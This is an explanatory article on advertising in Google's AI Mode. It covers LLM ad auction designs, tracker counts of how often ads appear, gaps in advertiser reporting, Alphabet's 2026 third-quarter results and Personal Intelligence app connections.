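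Suppose an airline and a hotel share an ad for a vacation. The airline's model gives the word "flight" an 80% chance of coming next, and the hotel's model gives it 20%. If the airline bids $3 and the hotel bids $1, averaging the two models in proportion to their bids gives "flight" a 65% chance. Dütting and colleagues proved that such an auction has good incentives if a higher bid always moves the text toward what the bidder prefers. This let them design a version of the second-price rule that doesn't require advertisers to put a dollar value on every possible sentence, which would be impossible in practice.

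Many AI systems look up relevant documents before they write. In 2024, Hajiaghayi and colleagues proposed looking up ads in a similar way. Their auction chooses an ad for each segment of the answer, such as a paragraph. Each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and its chance of being chosen is proportional to that score. If three ads score 6, 3 and 1, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%.

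In the textbook auction, the ad with a score of 6 would win every time. Here the smaller advertisers sometimes appear, which somewhat reduces total value. Hajiaghayi and colleagues showed that the rule maximizes a measure of welfare that balances efficiency with fairness. They also derived prices under which advertisers do best by bidding honestly.

Researchers from both of the earlier Google projects worked on a more recent paper, *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025). In its model, an answer has several places where an ad could go, each with its own surrounding text. Each advertiser can have at most one place, each place can hold at most one ad, and the auctioneer limits the total number of ads. The same ad may do well in one paragraph and badly in another, so the auction needs a separate click prediction for every combination of ad and place.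 For example, a pool vacuum ad would probably get more clicks beside advice on vacuuming than beside advice on testing the water.

The auctioneer also chooses the order of the content and tells the language model to write the answer in that order. If readers' clicks don't depend on the order, the auctioneer can find the best arrangement efficiently. If readers go from top to bottom and may stop early, Balseiro and colleagues offer an approximately optimal solution.

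This gives the ads more influence than anything Google has described for AI Mode. In the pool example, the auction might put the vacuuming advice first because the vacuum ad is valuable, even if it would be better to test the water first. Such an auction would need some way to account for the harm to the reader.

Some designs are also hard to run for many simultaneous users because, as *LLM-Auction* (2025) points out, they need extra computation from a language model for every advertiser or every candidate answer. The paper proposes combining the auction with the writing by training the model to take account of advertisers' interests as it generates the answer. This could be much faster, but an advertiser or a court might find it harder to check why a particular company appeared, because no separate auction would pick the winners before the model starts to write.

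## How often ads appear and what advertisers can measure

Google does not seem to have said what share of AI Mode answers carry ads. The available figures come from companies that run searches in bulk, record the ads that appear, and sell this kind of tracking to advertisers. In counts published in the summer of 2026, Adthena found ads on 5.8% of its queries and SE Ranking found them on 29%.

### Two counts of AI Mode ads

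*Google AI Mode ads* (Froggatt, 2026) reports that Adthena tracked about 850,000 US queries from April to June, and AI Mode showed ads on 5.8% of them. The company also looked more closely at the 35,892 AI Mode ads it recorded from August 3 to 16, which came from 6,120 advertisers and appeared on more than 11,000 prompts. Froggatt, who works in marketing at Adthena, calls the data a signal of how AI Mode behaves, "not a census of every ad served".

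The July report that nearly a third of commercial search terms had text ads came from SE Ranking's count. The company checked 50,032 US keywords on June 30, about 2,500 in each of 20 niches, and found text ads on 14,733, or 29.45%, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries*. The count excluded product carousels, so an answer with only shopping ads presumably counted as having none.

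Ads appeared for 24% of keywords that cost less than $2 a click and 54% of those that cost $10 or more. However, Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Ads Rarely Match The Sources It Cites* points out that SE Ranking didn't publish the number of keywords in each price band. Expensive keywords could also be concentrated in niches that have many ads for other reasons.

The share of keywords with ads varied even more by niche, from 72% for pets to under 3% for healthcare. Adthena also found few healthcare ads, and none for legal services or banking. This resembles Google's policy on sensitive subjects in AI Overviews. But that policy also covers finance, and Adthena found that the personal finance sites NerdWallet and LendingTree were among the most visible advertisers in AI Mode. It also recorded ads for travel credit cards. Google may have looser rules for AI Mode, or it may define finance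 narrowly.

### Why 5.8% and 29% can both be right

The two percentages have different denominators. Adthena divides by all the queries it tracked, while SE Ranking divides by commercial keywords it selected because they were likely to trigger text ads.

Suppose people ask AI Mode 1,000 questions, 200 of which suggest an interest in buying something. If ads appear in the answers to 58 of those 200 questions and none of the other 800, the ad rate is 29% for commercial questions and 5.8% for all questions.

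SE Ranking's overall figure also depends on its equal treatment of niches. If pets and healthcare were the only two niches and each supplied half the keywords, the overall share with ads would be about 38%. If people asked nine healthcare questions for every one about pets, the share would be under 10%. Timing may also explain some of the gap between SE Ranking's and Adthena's figures, because SE Ranking checked on the last day of the quarter that Adthena averaged.

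Different denominators may not fully explain the fivefold gap between Adthena's and SE Ranking's figures for AI Mode, because the two companies' figures for OpenAI's ChatGPT appear to be close. Adthena's *AI Search Ads* puts the share of US queries with ads in ChatGPT at more than four times the share in AI Mode. That would be over 23% if Adthena used the same 5.8% for AI Mode. SE Ranking found ads on 26% of commercial prompts in ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land.

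If most of Adthena's queries had nothing to do with shopping, its ChatGPT figure should also be well below SE Ranking's, but it isn't. ChatGPT may show ads on many non-commercial questions, or SE Ranking's figure for AI Mode may be unusually high because the company picked keywords that tend to trigger Google's text ads.

Comparisons between AI Mode and AI Overviews also need care. In April 2026, Adthena reported ads in AI Overviews on 0.12% of the US queries it tracked, according to PPC Land, about a fiftieth of its later figure for AI Mode. But AI Mode responds to every question, while many ordinary searches produce no AI Overview in which an ad could appear.

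SE Ranking's *An AI Mode ads tracker*, a sales page, calls 29% a likely minimum because AI Mode's results vary so much. That is reasonable for the share of keywords that ever show an ad, since a keyword without one on June 30 might have had one the next day. But the variation doesn't make 29% a likely minimum for the share of answers with ads. If each of 100 keywords shows an ad half the time, a single check will find ads on about 50 of them, which is the correct share of answers even though all 100 keywords sometimes show ads.

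Neither company measured what real users see. Trackers choose queries that interest advertisers, so they probably include too few questions about homework or history. The true share of answers with ads could therefore be below 5.8%. But both counts came before Google launched multi-turn ads and let exact and phrase match keywords into AI Mode, and either change could have raised the share.

### Whether answers now carry more ads

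SE Ranking also found that 71.1% of answers with text ads had two ads underneath and 28.9% had one, so none had three or four. That averages about 1.7 ads per answer with ads, which matches the total of 25,243 ad appearances in TechWyse's *Google AI Mode Serves Text Ads on 29% of Commercial Queries*.

This is some evidence that the four text ads in Patel's November screenshot were new. If even one in 1,000 of the answers with ads had carried four in June, SE Ranking should have found about 15 of them. But the company's software may have recorded no more than two ads per answer, or its keywords may have missed the subjects where four appear.

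Adthena's August figures are harder to interpret. They average roughly three ads per prompt, which is more than SE Ranking's maximum of two per answer. But Adthena may have run the same prompt several times during the two weeks, and a prompt that showed one ad in each of three runs would also add three ads to the total.

The single answers that Schwartz and Rijo described in November can't show whether the typical answer has more ads than it did in the summer. The most direct test would be to recheck SE Ranking's 50,032 keywords and count the ads the same way. SE Ranking sells a tool that tracks ads in AI Mode from month to month, so it may already have much of the data.

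### Advertisers and cited sources

SE Ranking also checked whether an answer's sources included the companies that advertised under it. The sources included the advertiser's website in only 11.5% of cases and the exact page the ad linked to in 2%. Advertisers' websites appeared in the unpaid results of ordinary search for the same keywords only about 15% of the time.

The low figure for exact pages is partly because companies often build pages for ad campaigns without intending them to rank in search, so the figure for whole websites is more informative. SE Ranking also compared advertisers with similar websites that didn't advertise and found that AI Mode cited the advertisers no more often, though Search Engine Journal notes that SE Ranking gave few details.

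These findings are evidence against the suspicion that companies can pay to be cited as sources. They also mean that a reader who clicks on an ad will usually land on a site that AI Mode did not cite. The study covered only text ads, so it provides little evidence about paid entries within the answer, such as Highlighted Answers.

### What Google reports to advertisers

Google tells advertisers how often their ads appeared, how many clicks and sales they led to, and what they cost, but not how much of this came from AI Mode. Ginny Marvin, Google's Ads Liaison, confirmed after the company's May 2026 marketing event that it groups ads in AI Mode and AI Overviews with other top-of-page ads in its reports, according to Search Engine Land's *Ginny Marvin clarifies AI Max, AI Search ads*. An ad at the end of a long AI Mode answer therefore seems to count as a "top" ad, as does an ad that people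 see first in ordinary search.

Advertisers also get a search terms report, which lists searches that triggered their ads. For AI Mode, the report may not show what the person typed. Google's help text describes the term shown as "the best approximation of the user's intent", PPC Land reported. A question about a green pool might appear as "pool vacuum cleaners".

Search Engine Journal suggests a short summary may be easier to review than a long prompt or a search that starts from a picture. But advertisers use the report to learn how customers talk and to find searches to block, and both are harder if Google has already rewritten the search. For example, a company that sells pool vacuums but doesn't repair them would want to know if its ads were appearing on questions about repairs, but a summary could leave out the mention of repairs.

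*AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports* (Kerhoas, 2026) analyzed more than 400 Google Ads accounts and found no clear shift toward longer queries in their search terms reports. AI Mode queries tend to be much longer than traditional searches, so the average length might rise if the reports reproduced them word for word, but the increase could be too small to notice. If 3% of the listed searches had 12 words and the rest had four, the average would rise only from 4 to 4.24 words.

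Google's reporting has changed since the summer, but mainly for AI Max. In September, Google added a report on the "Search Ads journey", according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Ads New AI Max Reporting For Search Ads Journey*. By late October, the search terms report had four new columns for AI Max campaigns, showing the source of the match, the landing page, the headline and the description. Google's help page didn't yet list them, Rijo (2026) noted in *Google Ads search terms report adds 4 source columns for AI Max*. In November, Google introduced a tracking parameter that identifies clicks from AI Max.

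None of these additions appears to identify AI Mode. A click marked as AI Max could have come from AI Mode or ordinary search, because AI Max campaigns run in both. Campaigns without AI Max can also reach AI Mode.

As of November 22, Google also gave advertisers no results by conversation turn and had published nothing on how often multi-turn ads run, according to Rijo. The seller of the phone case in Schwartz's test could not tell from Google's reports whether its ad did better under a first question or a follow-up.

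Website owners, who pay nothing to appear in search, can already see how often their sites appear in Google's AI features. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a dedicated view of these appearances, covering features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode. The reports became available worldwide on August 31 but omit clicks and queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google gives every site AI search reports, minus the clicks and queries*). Google can evidently count appearances in AI features separately, so it has probably chosen not to provide a similar figure for ads.

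Google explains the gap on its help page for AI Overviews, saying that ads there are still in their early stages, that its reports focus on "what will be most actionable", and that it is considering what future reporting should look like. This focus makes some sense because advertisers can't opt out of AI Mode alone, but they could still respond to bad results by lowering their bids, rewriting their ads or moving money to another company's service.

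### Whether the ads pay

Suppose a company's top ads usually get 1,000 clicks a month and lead to 50 sales. After its ads start to appear in AI Mode, it gets 1,200 clicks and 54 sales. Sales per click have fallen from 5% to 4.5%, and the company wants to know whether AI Mode caused the drop.

| Possible explanation | Ordinary search | AI Mode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mode clicks are poor | 50 sales from 1,000 clicks | 4 sales from 200 clicks | 54 sales from 1,200 clicks |
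| Ordinary search got worse | 42 sales from 1,000 clicks | 12 sales from 200 clicks | 54 sales from 1,200 clicks |

In the first case, an AI Mode click is less than half as likely to lead to a sale as an ordinary search click. In the second, it is more likely to lead to one, and the real problem might be a competitor's discount. Google's reports would show the same total in both cases.

Even a separate AI Mode figure wouldn't show how many sales the ads added, because some of the 12 buyers might have found the company through ordinary search if AI Mode had shown no ads. To measure added sales, a company would need to compare similar groups of people who do and don't see its ads in AI Mode. Google could run this experiment, but advertisers have no setting to run it themselves.

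Froggatt writes that US advertisers instead watch for changes in click rates and prices in the campaigns that can reach AI Mode, and for changes in how visitors behave on their sites after the advertisers turn on AI Max. Froggatt considers this useful for seeing the general direction of change but close to hopeless for working out exactly what happened.

The wording of the ads also varies, which makes clicks harder to interpret. For a standard text ad, a company supplies up to 15 short headlines, and Google combines two or three of them each time the ad appears. In Adthena's August sample, no advertiser had the same combined headline on two different prompts. One credit card advertiser's ads began with "2026's Best Travel Cards" on two similar questions but ended differently. If one ad gets more clicks than another, the cause could be the headline, the question or the answer above the ad.

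Google is also testing a measure that estimates sales up to 180 days after someone interacts with an ad. This could help companies whose customers use AI Mode early in their research and buy much later, but Google would need to report AI Mode separately for companies to see which of those sales began there.

The expansion to ten more countries offers an alternative. A retailer that operates in both Canada and the UK could compare its sales in the two countries before and after October 28, while UK users still saw no ads in AI Mode. The comparison would be imperfect because Google hasn't said how quickly the ads reached Canadian users, and the period includes the start of the holiday shopping season. Outside trackers can record which ads appear, but not who clicks on them or what those people buy.

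## Why AI Mode earns less than ordinary search

On October 28, 2026, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors that AI Mode brings in less money than ordinary search and that its rapid growth had weighed on search revenue. He didn't say how much less, and Google doesn't publish revenue for AI Mode, so outsiders have to infer the gap and its causes from Alphabet's results, executives' remarks and the ads they can see.

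### The third-quarter results

Google's "Search and other" revenue, most of which comes from search ads, was $63.35 billion from July to September. That was 12% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Sundar Pichai had told investors that growth was 19% in the first quarter (*Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and 17% in the second (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). He also said in October that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but didn't give the rate.

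*Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) reports search revenue of $63.27 billion for the second quarter, so revenue barely rose in the third. The growth rates imply that it rose by 4% or 5% between the same quarters of 2025.

*Google Says Ads In AI Mode Earning Less Than Traditional Search Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes several reasons Schindler gave for the slowdown. Exchange rates were "the single largest driver". Alphabet reports in dollars, so its sales in other currencies convert to fewer dollars when the dollar is stronger. The end of the European Union's customs exemption for low-value parcels also affected some retailers in Asia and the Pacific. Media and entertainment companies had spent heavily in the second quarter because of the FIFA World Cup, which had more matches in June than in July.

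Schindler added that strong growth in AI Mode queries had contributed to the slowdown, because of "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode". He presented this as one of several causes and didn't say how much of the slowdown it explained. The Register's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), treats it as the cause.

Schindler's remark was about AI Mode as a whole, but Schwartz's headline compares ads in AI Mode with ads in ordinary search. AI Mode could earn less per query even if each ad earned as much as one in ordinary search, because fewer of its answers might have ads.

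### What clicks and prices show

Alphabet's earnings release left out two numbers that appeared in its quarterly filing with US regulators. Paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the average cost per click rose 4%, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Multiplied together, they account for the growth in revenue:

1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123, or about 12%.

Over the first nine months of 2026, paid clicks rose 11% and the cost per click rose 4%. Click growth must therefore have been around 12% or 13% in the first half, before it fell to 8% in the third quarter. Price growth hardly changed, so most of the slowdown came from weaker click growth.

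This is consistent with more searches moving to a product where people click on fewer ads. But Alphabet's count of paid clicks also includes Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, and the World Cup and the new parcel rules could also have reduced clicks.

The steady prices are harder to reconcile with Schindler's statement about exchange rates, which directly affect the dollar value of foreign clicks but not their number. If exchange rates were the largest cause of the slowdown, something else must have raised the average price enough to offset most of their effect. Google may have lost mainly cheap clicks, for example. The figures are also rounded, and they compare the third quarter with the whole first half, while Schindler compared it with the second quarter alone.

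Google has not published how much queries grew. If they grew by more than 8%, it got fewer paid clicks per query than a year earlier. If they grew by more than 12%, it also earned less per query.

### How revenue can grow more slowly than searches

An invented example shows how AI Mode could cause this. Suppose an ordinary query earns Google 1 unit of revenue on average and an AI Mode query earns 0.5. At first, people make 100 queries, 10 of them in AI Mode, and Google earns 95 units. A year later, they make 120 queries, 30 of them (25%) in AI Mode.

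| | Ordinary queries | AI Mode queries | All queries | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 90 | 10 | 100 | 95 |
| Second year, all new AI Mode queries are additional | 90 | 30 | 120 | 105 |
| Second year, half of them replace ordinary queries | 80 | 30 | 110 | 95 |

In the second row, queries rise by 20% but revenue rises by only 10.5%. Ordinary search still earns 90 units from 90 queries, but the 20 added queries earn less on average than the old ones, so Google's average revenue per query falls from 0.95 to 0.875.

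AI Mode has grown just as much in the third row, but Google does worse because half of the new AI Mode queries replace ordinary ones that would have earned twice as much. Total queries are up 10%, but revenue hasn't grown.

Schindler told investors that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them. In this example, Google gains if more than half of AI Mode queries are incremental. If an AI Mode query earned only 0.2 units, more than four in five would have to be incremental. Google would also lose more if one AI Mode question replaced several ordinary searches, as a request for a complete guide to building a website might.

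The example also shows why Google has more reason to work on AI Mode ads as AI Mode grows. Raising revenue per AI Mode query from 0.5 to 0.6 units would add only 1 unit in the first year but 3 in the second, when total revenue would grow by nearly 14% instead of 10.5%.

### Possible reasons for the gap

The best-supported reason is that Google showed AI Mode ads only in the United States throughout the third quarter. If half of ordinary search revenue came from the US, and people in each country used AI Mode to the same extent, AI Mode would earn half as much per query worldwide as ordinary search, even if it earned as much per query in the US.

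AI Mode probably also had fewer ads within the US. In SE Ranking's June count, answers had at most two text ads, half the number that ordinary search can show in one group. But AdExchanger's *Google shakes off its troubles and outperforms on revenue yet again* points out that many ordinary searches have no ads either, because they have no perceived commercial value. A fair comparison would need the share of queries with ads in each product, counted the same way.

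People may also click less on the ads they do see, especially when the ads come after a full answer. This seems likely, but there is little direct evidence because Google hasn't published click rates for AI Mode.

Schwartz notes that Google has said ads earn about the same with AI Overviews as without them. If so, an AI-written answer doesn't by itself stop people from clicking on ads. But AI Overviews appear on ordinary results pages, with the usual ads and links, so AI Mode could have a different effect.

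How easily Google could fix the shortfall depends on whether it comes from showing fewer ads or from people clicking them less often. Suppose ordinary search shows ads on 20 of every 100 queries, gets a click on one in five of those, and charges $2 a click. It would earn $8 per 100 queries. AI Mode would earn $4 if it showed ads on 10 queries, or if it showed them on 20 and people clicked half as often. Google could fix the first problem by showing ads on more queries, but the second would be harder because it depends on what people do after reading an answer.

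Some of the gap may arise because revenue is measured per query. If a shopper used to make two ordinary searches and click on one ad, and now asks five questions in AI Mode and clicks on one ad, Google's revenue per query falls by 60%, although it earns the same amount from the shopper. Schwartz points out that AI Mode encourages people to search far more often, and that multi-turn ads let Google show ads on those additional searches.

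AI Mode queries may be less valuable to advertisers. Schindler said many of them are "upper funnel", a marketing term for the early stage when people are learning about a subject and haven't decided what to buy. Someone who asks how heat pumps work may buy one in a year, but an installer would usually pay more to reach someone asking for a quote.

The length of AI Mode questions is weaker evidence, because a long question can be about homework as easily as about a purchase. Schindler's claim that most AI Mode queries are additional may be more relevant. If people did not make these searches before, many of the searches were probably not about urgent purchases.

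On December 7, Nick Fox, the Google senior vice president whose responsibilities include Search, said the company was deliberately putting user adoption ahead of immediate revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Google Executive Says Search Query Growth Hit Five-Year High in Q3* (2026). Fox described AI Overviews and AI Mode as the first step and said the advertising phase would come later and "will take some time".

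This explanation is convenient for a company whose new product earns less than its old one, but Google's record partly supports it. Google waited about a year after AI Mode had reached most of the world before showing ads in it outside the US. It may instead have been waiting until the ads worked well enough, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference from the delay alone.

Google's restraint in showing ads can explain why AI Mode has had few of them, but not why people might click on them less or why advertisers might pay less per click. The limited rollout clearly accounts for a large part of the earnings gap with ordinary search, but public figures aren't enough to determine how much of the gap would remain without it.

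### Whether the gap will close

Google expects AI Mode's revenue to improve. Schindler said ad experiments had "shown promising results" and that the company was now showing ads to more users and on more queries in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. He gave no figures from the experiments and didn't say when AI Mode would catch up with ordinary search.

The geographic part of the gap should shrink as Google adds countries. It added ten on October 28, too late to affect the third quarter. They include Canada and Australia, where advertisers tend to pay well, but also several where clicks are usually much cheaper.

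For the early-stage questions, Google is relying partly on AI Max. In July, Google said the product reached searches that had been harder to make money from, Search Engine Journal reported. Schindler had said in 2025 that AI Max "unlocked billions of net-new queries" by matching advertisers to searches they had not been reaching, according to AdExchanger. More recently, Google has tested what Fox called discovery ads, for people exploring a type of product.

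A useful precedent is YouTube Shorts, the short vertical videos Google introduced to compete with TikTok. They quickly became popular with viewers, and analysts worried that they would replace longer videos that earned more. In AdExchanger's *Based on its Q3 earnings maybe aiphabet should just change its name*, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asks how Shorts' revenue compares with their popularity, and Schindler responds with a figure for daily views. A year later, Google said in its third-quarter 2025 results that Shorts earned more per hour watched than traditional in-stream video, Search Engine Journal reported.

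YouTube Shorts are evidence that Google can make a product popular first and make money from it later. That took about four years after their worldwide release in 2021, and AI Mode is less than two years old. But Google can put an ad between two Shorts, where viewers have to watch it or swipe past it, while people using AI Mode can read the answer and leave without looking at the ads below. Advertisers also usually pay for a search ad only when someone clicks on it, while some video advertisers pay for views.

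AI Mode is also being compared with one of the most profitable advertising products ever built. Ordinary search earns so much because people often search for something just before they buy it.

Duane Forrester, a search consultant and former Microsoft employee, is more skeptical. In *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow* (Forrester, 2026), he argues that every reason Google gave for the slowdown is temporary except one, presumably AI Mode. World Cup spending was bound to end, and the parcel rules will stop affecting the growth rate once they have been in force for a year.

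Whether AI Mode belongs in a different category depends on what "temporary" means. In the invented example, AI Mode slows revenue growth only while its share of queries is rising. If the share settled at 25% and AI Mode still earned less per query than ordinary search, revenue could again grow as fast as queries, but Google would earn less per query overall than it used to.

Some causes of the gap may be built into the product, which is a better reason for doubt. If AI Mode works well, people can compare products and rule some out without visiting several websites, so advertisers get fewer chances at a paid click. Google can add ad slots, but the auction examples showed that another slot doesn't always add income. Advertisers with fixed budgets might also pay for AI Mode clicks by spending less on ordinary search.

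Fewer clicks could earn Google as much if advertisers paid more for each one. They might, because a person who clicks after a long conversation may be closer to buying than one who clicks on the first ad they see. Google hasn't published prices for AI Mode clicks, so it is unclear whether this is happening.

The gap will probably narrow, since Google had only just begun to show the ads outside the US. AI Mode is much less certain to earn as much per query as ordinary search. The best public test would be to compare the two in the US, where Google has had the most time to develop the ads, but only Google has the data.

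### AI spending and the fall in Alphabet's shares

Google is trying to raise AI Mode's revenue while spending heavily on the computers that run its AI. Alphabet spent about $51 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter. About two thirds went to servers and networking equipment and the rest to building data centers, according to The Register's report on Slashdot.

Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus its capital expenditure, was minus $9.1 billion. The German financial site marktEINBLICKE asked in *Alphabet* (marktEINBLICKE, 2026) whether the company was changing from a business that generates a lot of cash into an AI company that needs a lot of capital. Rijo reports that Alphabet's filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and another $130.5 billion for data center and energy leases that have not yet started.

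According to the filing, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine over Android, which may make the cash figure look worse than the underlying business. If Alphabet paid it in the third quarter, the fine would account for more than half of the negative cash flow.

Alphabet is still very profitable, with operating income up 30% to $40.58 billion. Roughly four fifths of the increase came from Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to businesses. Cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.71 billion, so Alphabet has a way to recover its AI spending besides search ads. Advertising provided about 64% of Alphabet's revenue, down from 72% a year earlier, according to *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

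If Search revenue had grown by 17% again instead of 12%, Alphabet would have taken in about $2.8 billion more, less than a third of the $9.1 billion cash shortfall.

On October 29, Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% to $283.82. According to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026), the drop was their worst since trading began in 2004 and reduced Alphabet's market value by $482 billion.

Many headlines linked the fall in Alphabet's shares to AI Mode, but investors had other bad news. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share, while analysts had expected about $3.01 (TechSpot, 2026, *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%*). An Israeli technology site listed a loss on Alphabet's stake in SpaceX and negative cash flow alongside AI Mode (מנדזיצקי, 2026, *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%*).

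Alphabet's net income fell by $8.5 billion, which Xinhua attributes largely to the company's investments in other companies. The Register suggested that AI spending had reduced profit. Those investments lost $8.66 billion in the quarter after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier, a swing of $19.4 billion before tax. The loss came to about 70 cents a share before tax, so it could also explain much of the gap between actual and expected earnings if analysts had not allowed for it.

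Investors often ignore gains and losses of this kind because they reveal little about the main business. They may have cared more about slower search growth and negative cash flow, both of which could continue. But a share price combines the judgments of many people, and no one can reliably divide a one-day fall among causes that became public within a few hours of each other.

### Whether the fourth ad was a response to the results

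Schwartz reported the four-ad answer on November 4, a week after the results and six days after the share fall. Google had just told investors that AI Mode earned too little and that it would show more ads there. The timing could suggest that Google added the fourth ad to reassure them.

The timing fits, but the fourth ad may have had nothing to do with the results. Nobody outside Google knows when four-ad answers began, and Google might have tested another slot even without pressure from investors, since AI Mode was still getting its first ads.

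Google's broader push began well before October. Direct Offers, Sponsored Stores, Highlighted Answers and the shopping carousels inside answers all predate the results. Schwartz reported the expansion to ten countries on the evening of October 28, the day before the shares fell. Google must have prepared the expansion earlier, since it involved ads in all ten countries and a new feature in the US.

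Google may have known about the weak revenue before it led to the share fall, because it can see every day what AI Mode earns. It could have started adding ads in the summer because revenue per query was low, and told investors about the problem only in October. Schindler's remarks support this version, because he followed the admission about low revenue with a plan for more ads.

The share fall is a less likely cause. It's possible, since Google could probably change the number of slots within six days, but the only evidence for it is the order of events.

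On October 30, the same week, a user named Len Raleigh posted that the AI Mode button had disappeared from the search bar in one Chrome session. Some reports linked this to the share fall, suggesting that Google might be retreating from a product that earned too little. Schwartz could not reproduce it, and Rijo notes that Google has been moving and testing AI Mode buttons since June 2025. Observers could use the share fall to explain both more ads in AI Mode and less promotion of it, which shows how easily people can read a motive into a test.

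### How ChatGPT and Claude are funded

OpenAI pays for ChatGPT with subscriptions, sales to businesses and developers, and advertising. It began testing ads in the US in early 2026, but only for people using the free version or the cheapest paid plan.

Anthropic took the opposite position, saying in February 2026 that it would keep its AI assistant, Claude, free of ads and rely on business contracts and paid subscriptions. Its free users therefore bring in no money directly, but some may later subscribe.

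Google sells AI subscriptions, but AI Mode is free to use, so ads have to cover most of its cost. When someone uses AI Mode instead of ordinary search, Google may lose an ad click it would otherwise have sold. OpenAI has no older search business to protect, so almost any money it makes from ads in ChatGPT is additional.

Competition also limits how many ads Google can put in AI Mode. If there are too many, some people may move to an assistant that has fewer or none, and Google would then lose their ordinary searches as well. But showing too few means that each person who moves from ordinary search to AI Mode costs Google money.

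## What Personal Intelligence does and what the pop-up asks

Google can earn more from AI Mode by showing more ads or by learning more about its users, which could make both the answers and the ads more relevant. It does the second through Personal Intelligence, which uses data from the Google apps that a person chooses to connect.

### A restaurant search, step by step

Suppose someone has booked a hotel in Chicago and asks AI Mode where to eat on the trip. Without Personal Intelligence, AI Mode may not have the destination, so it has to ask for it or give general advice. Google describes on a help page what can happen once the person connects Gmail and Google Photos.

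Google's models first search the emails and photos for anything relevant, which might include the hotel reservation, the flight itinerary and restaurants the person visited on earlier trips. The models then summarize what they found, perhaps as the hotel's address, the travel dates and a preference for Thai food. AI Mode uses the summary to recommend restaurants near the hotel.

AI Mode can find the hotel's address in an email, but it has to guess that the user likes Thai food. Google's launch announcement, *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, gives a similar example in which AI Mode suggests an old-fashioned ice cream parlor to a family because their photos include many ice cream selfies. Google warns that its systems can connect unrelated things or misunderstand the context. For instance, someone who booked the Chicago hotel for their parents might get restaurant suggestions for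 a trip they aren't taking. They can correct the mistake in a follow-up message.

Shopping works similarly. If a person asks for a coat, AI Mode can take the destination and dates from a flight confirmation and favor brands the person has bought before. In the launch announcement, a Google employee recalls looking for sneakers, seeing a new style from a brand they had just bought, and buying the shoes "instantly".

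Personal data can affect which companies appear in an answer even when nobody has paid for an ad. The search marketing agency iPullRank gave identical prompts to several test accounts and found that connecting Gmail changed which brands AI Mode mentioned, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Mode Now Pulls From Your Calendar*.

### Who can use it and what they can connect

Google launched Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in January 2026, in English only, for US subscribers to its paid AI Pro and AI Ultra plans. It opened the feature to free US accounts on March 17 (Google, *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026). In May, it began expanding the feature to nearly 200 countries and territories and 98 languages (Google, *100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, 2026).

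Users must be at least 18 and signed in to a personal Google account, with two settings turned on. Search Services History saves a person's searches and AI Mode's responses, and Personalized Recommendations lets Google tailor results to that history and other account data. According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, these replace older settings, and Google carried over people's previous choices. Many people therefore meet the requirements without making a new choice.

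Gmail and Photos were the first apps users could connect. Google later added Calendar, starting in the US. AI Mode can read and create Calendar events, so a person could ask it to find a restaurant for a free evening and then add the dinner to their schedule.

On November 23, 2026, Stein (2026) announced three more connections in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*: Google Wallet, which stores payment cards, tickets and passes; Google Drive; and the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant. The Wallet connection began rolling out that day and the other two were due "in the coming weeks", according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026). As of early December, there appear to be no reports that either has launched. Schenck (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*, writes that AI Mode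 could already see a user's Gemini history, so the Gemini connection may extend an existing one.

With Wallet connected, AI Mode can suggest ways to cut everyday spending or get more from credit card rewards. Google says AI Mode can read information from the accounts but can't move, manage or invest money. The Gemini app has had its own Wallet connection since mid-November. Its data can include payment methods and information from bank accounts the user has linked through services such as Plaid, according to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*. If AI Mode receives the same data, Google will learn much more from the connection than which cards someone carries.

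As of April 2026, people who connected Gmail or Photos to AI Mode also gave access to the rest of what Google calls its Search services, which include Search itself, Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. Someone who connects Gmail to get restaurant advice in AI Mode therefore also lets Google's shopping and hotel services use it.

Google uses a similar name for a different feature. Since July, people in the US have been able to link outside services such as Instacart and Canva to AI Mode, as Google announced in *Connect more of your apps to Search*. With Instacart linked, AI Mode can add the ingredients for a barbecue to the person's shopping cart. Search Engine Journal stresses that this is separate from Personal Intelligence. Linking Instacart lets AI Mode carry out a task there, while connecting Gmail mainly gives it information for its answers.

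### What the pop-up asks

The pop-up that Schwartz reported on November 6 has the headline "Supercharge Search with Personal Intelligence" and a blue button marked "Continue". In it, Google invites the user to "Make Search uniquely yours by connecting more of your Google apps" and says it will safeguard their information. The pop-up ends with the promise "You're in control and can change this anytime."

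The quoted text doesn't mention ads, AI training or human reviewers. Google may explain them on later screens, but neither Schwartz's report nor the screenshot he published shows what happens after someone selects "Continue". Schwartz describes the button as a way to configure the feature, so pressing it probably doesn't connect Gmail immediately.

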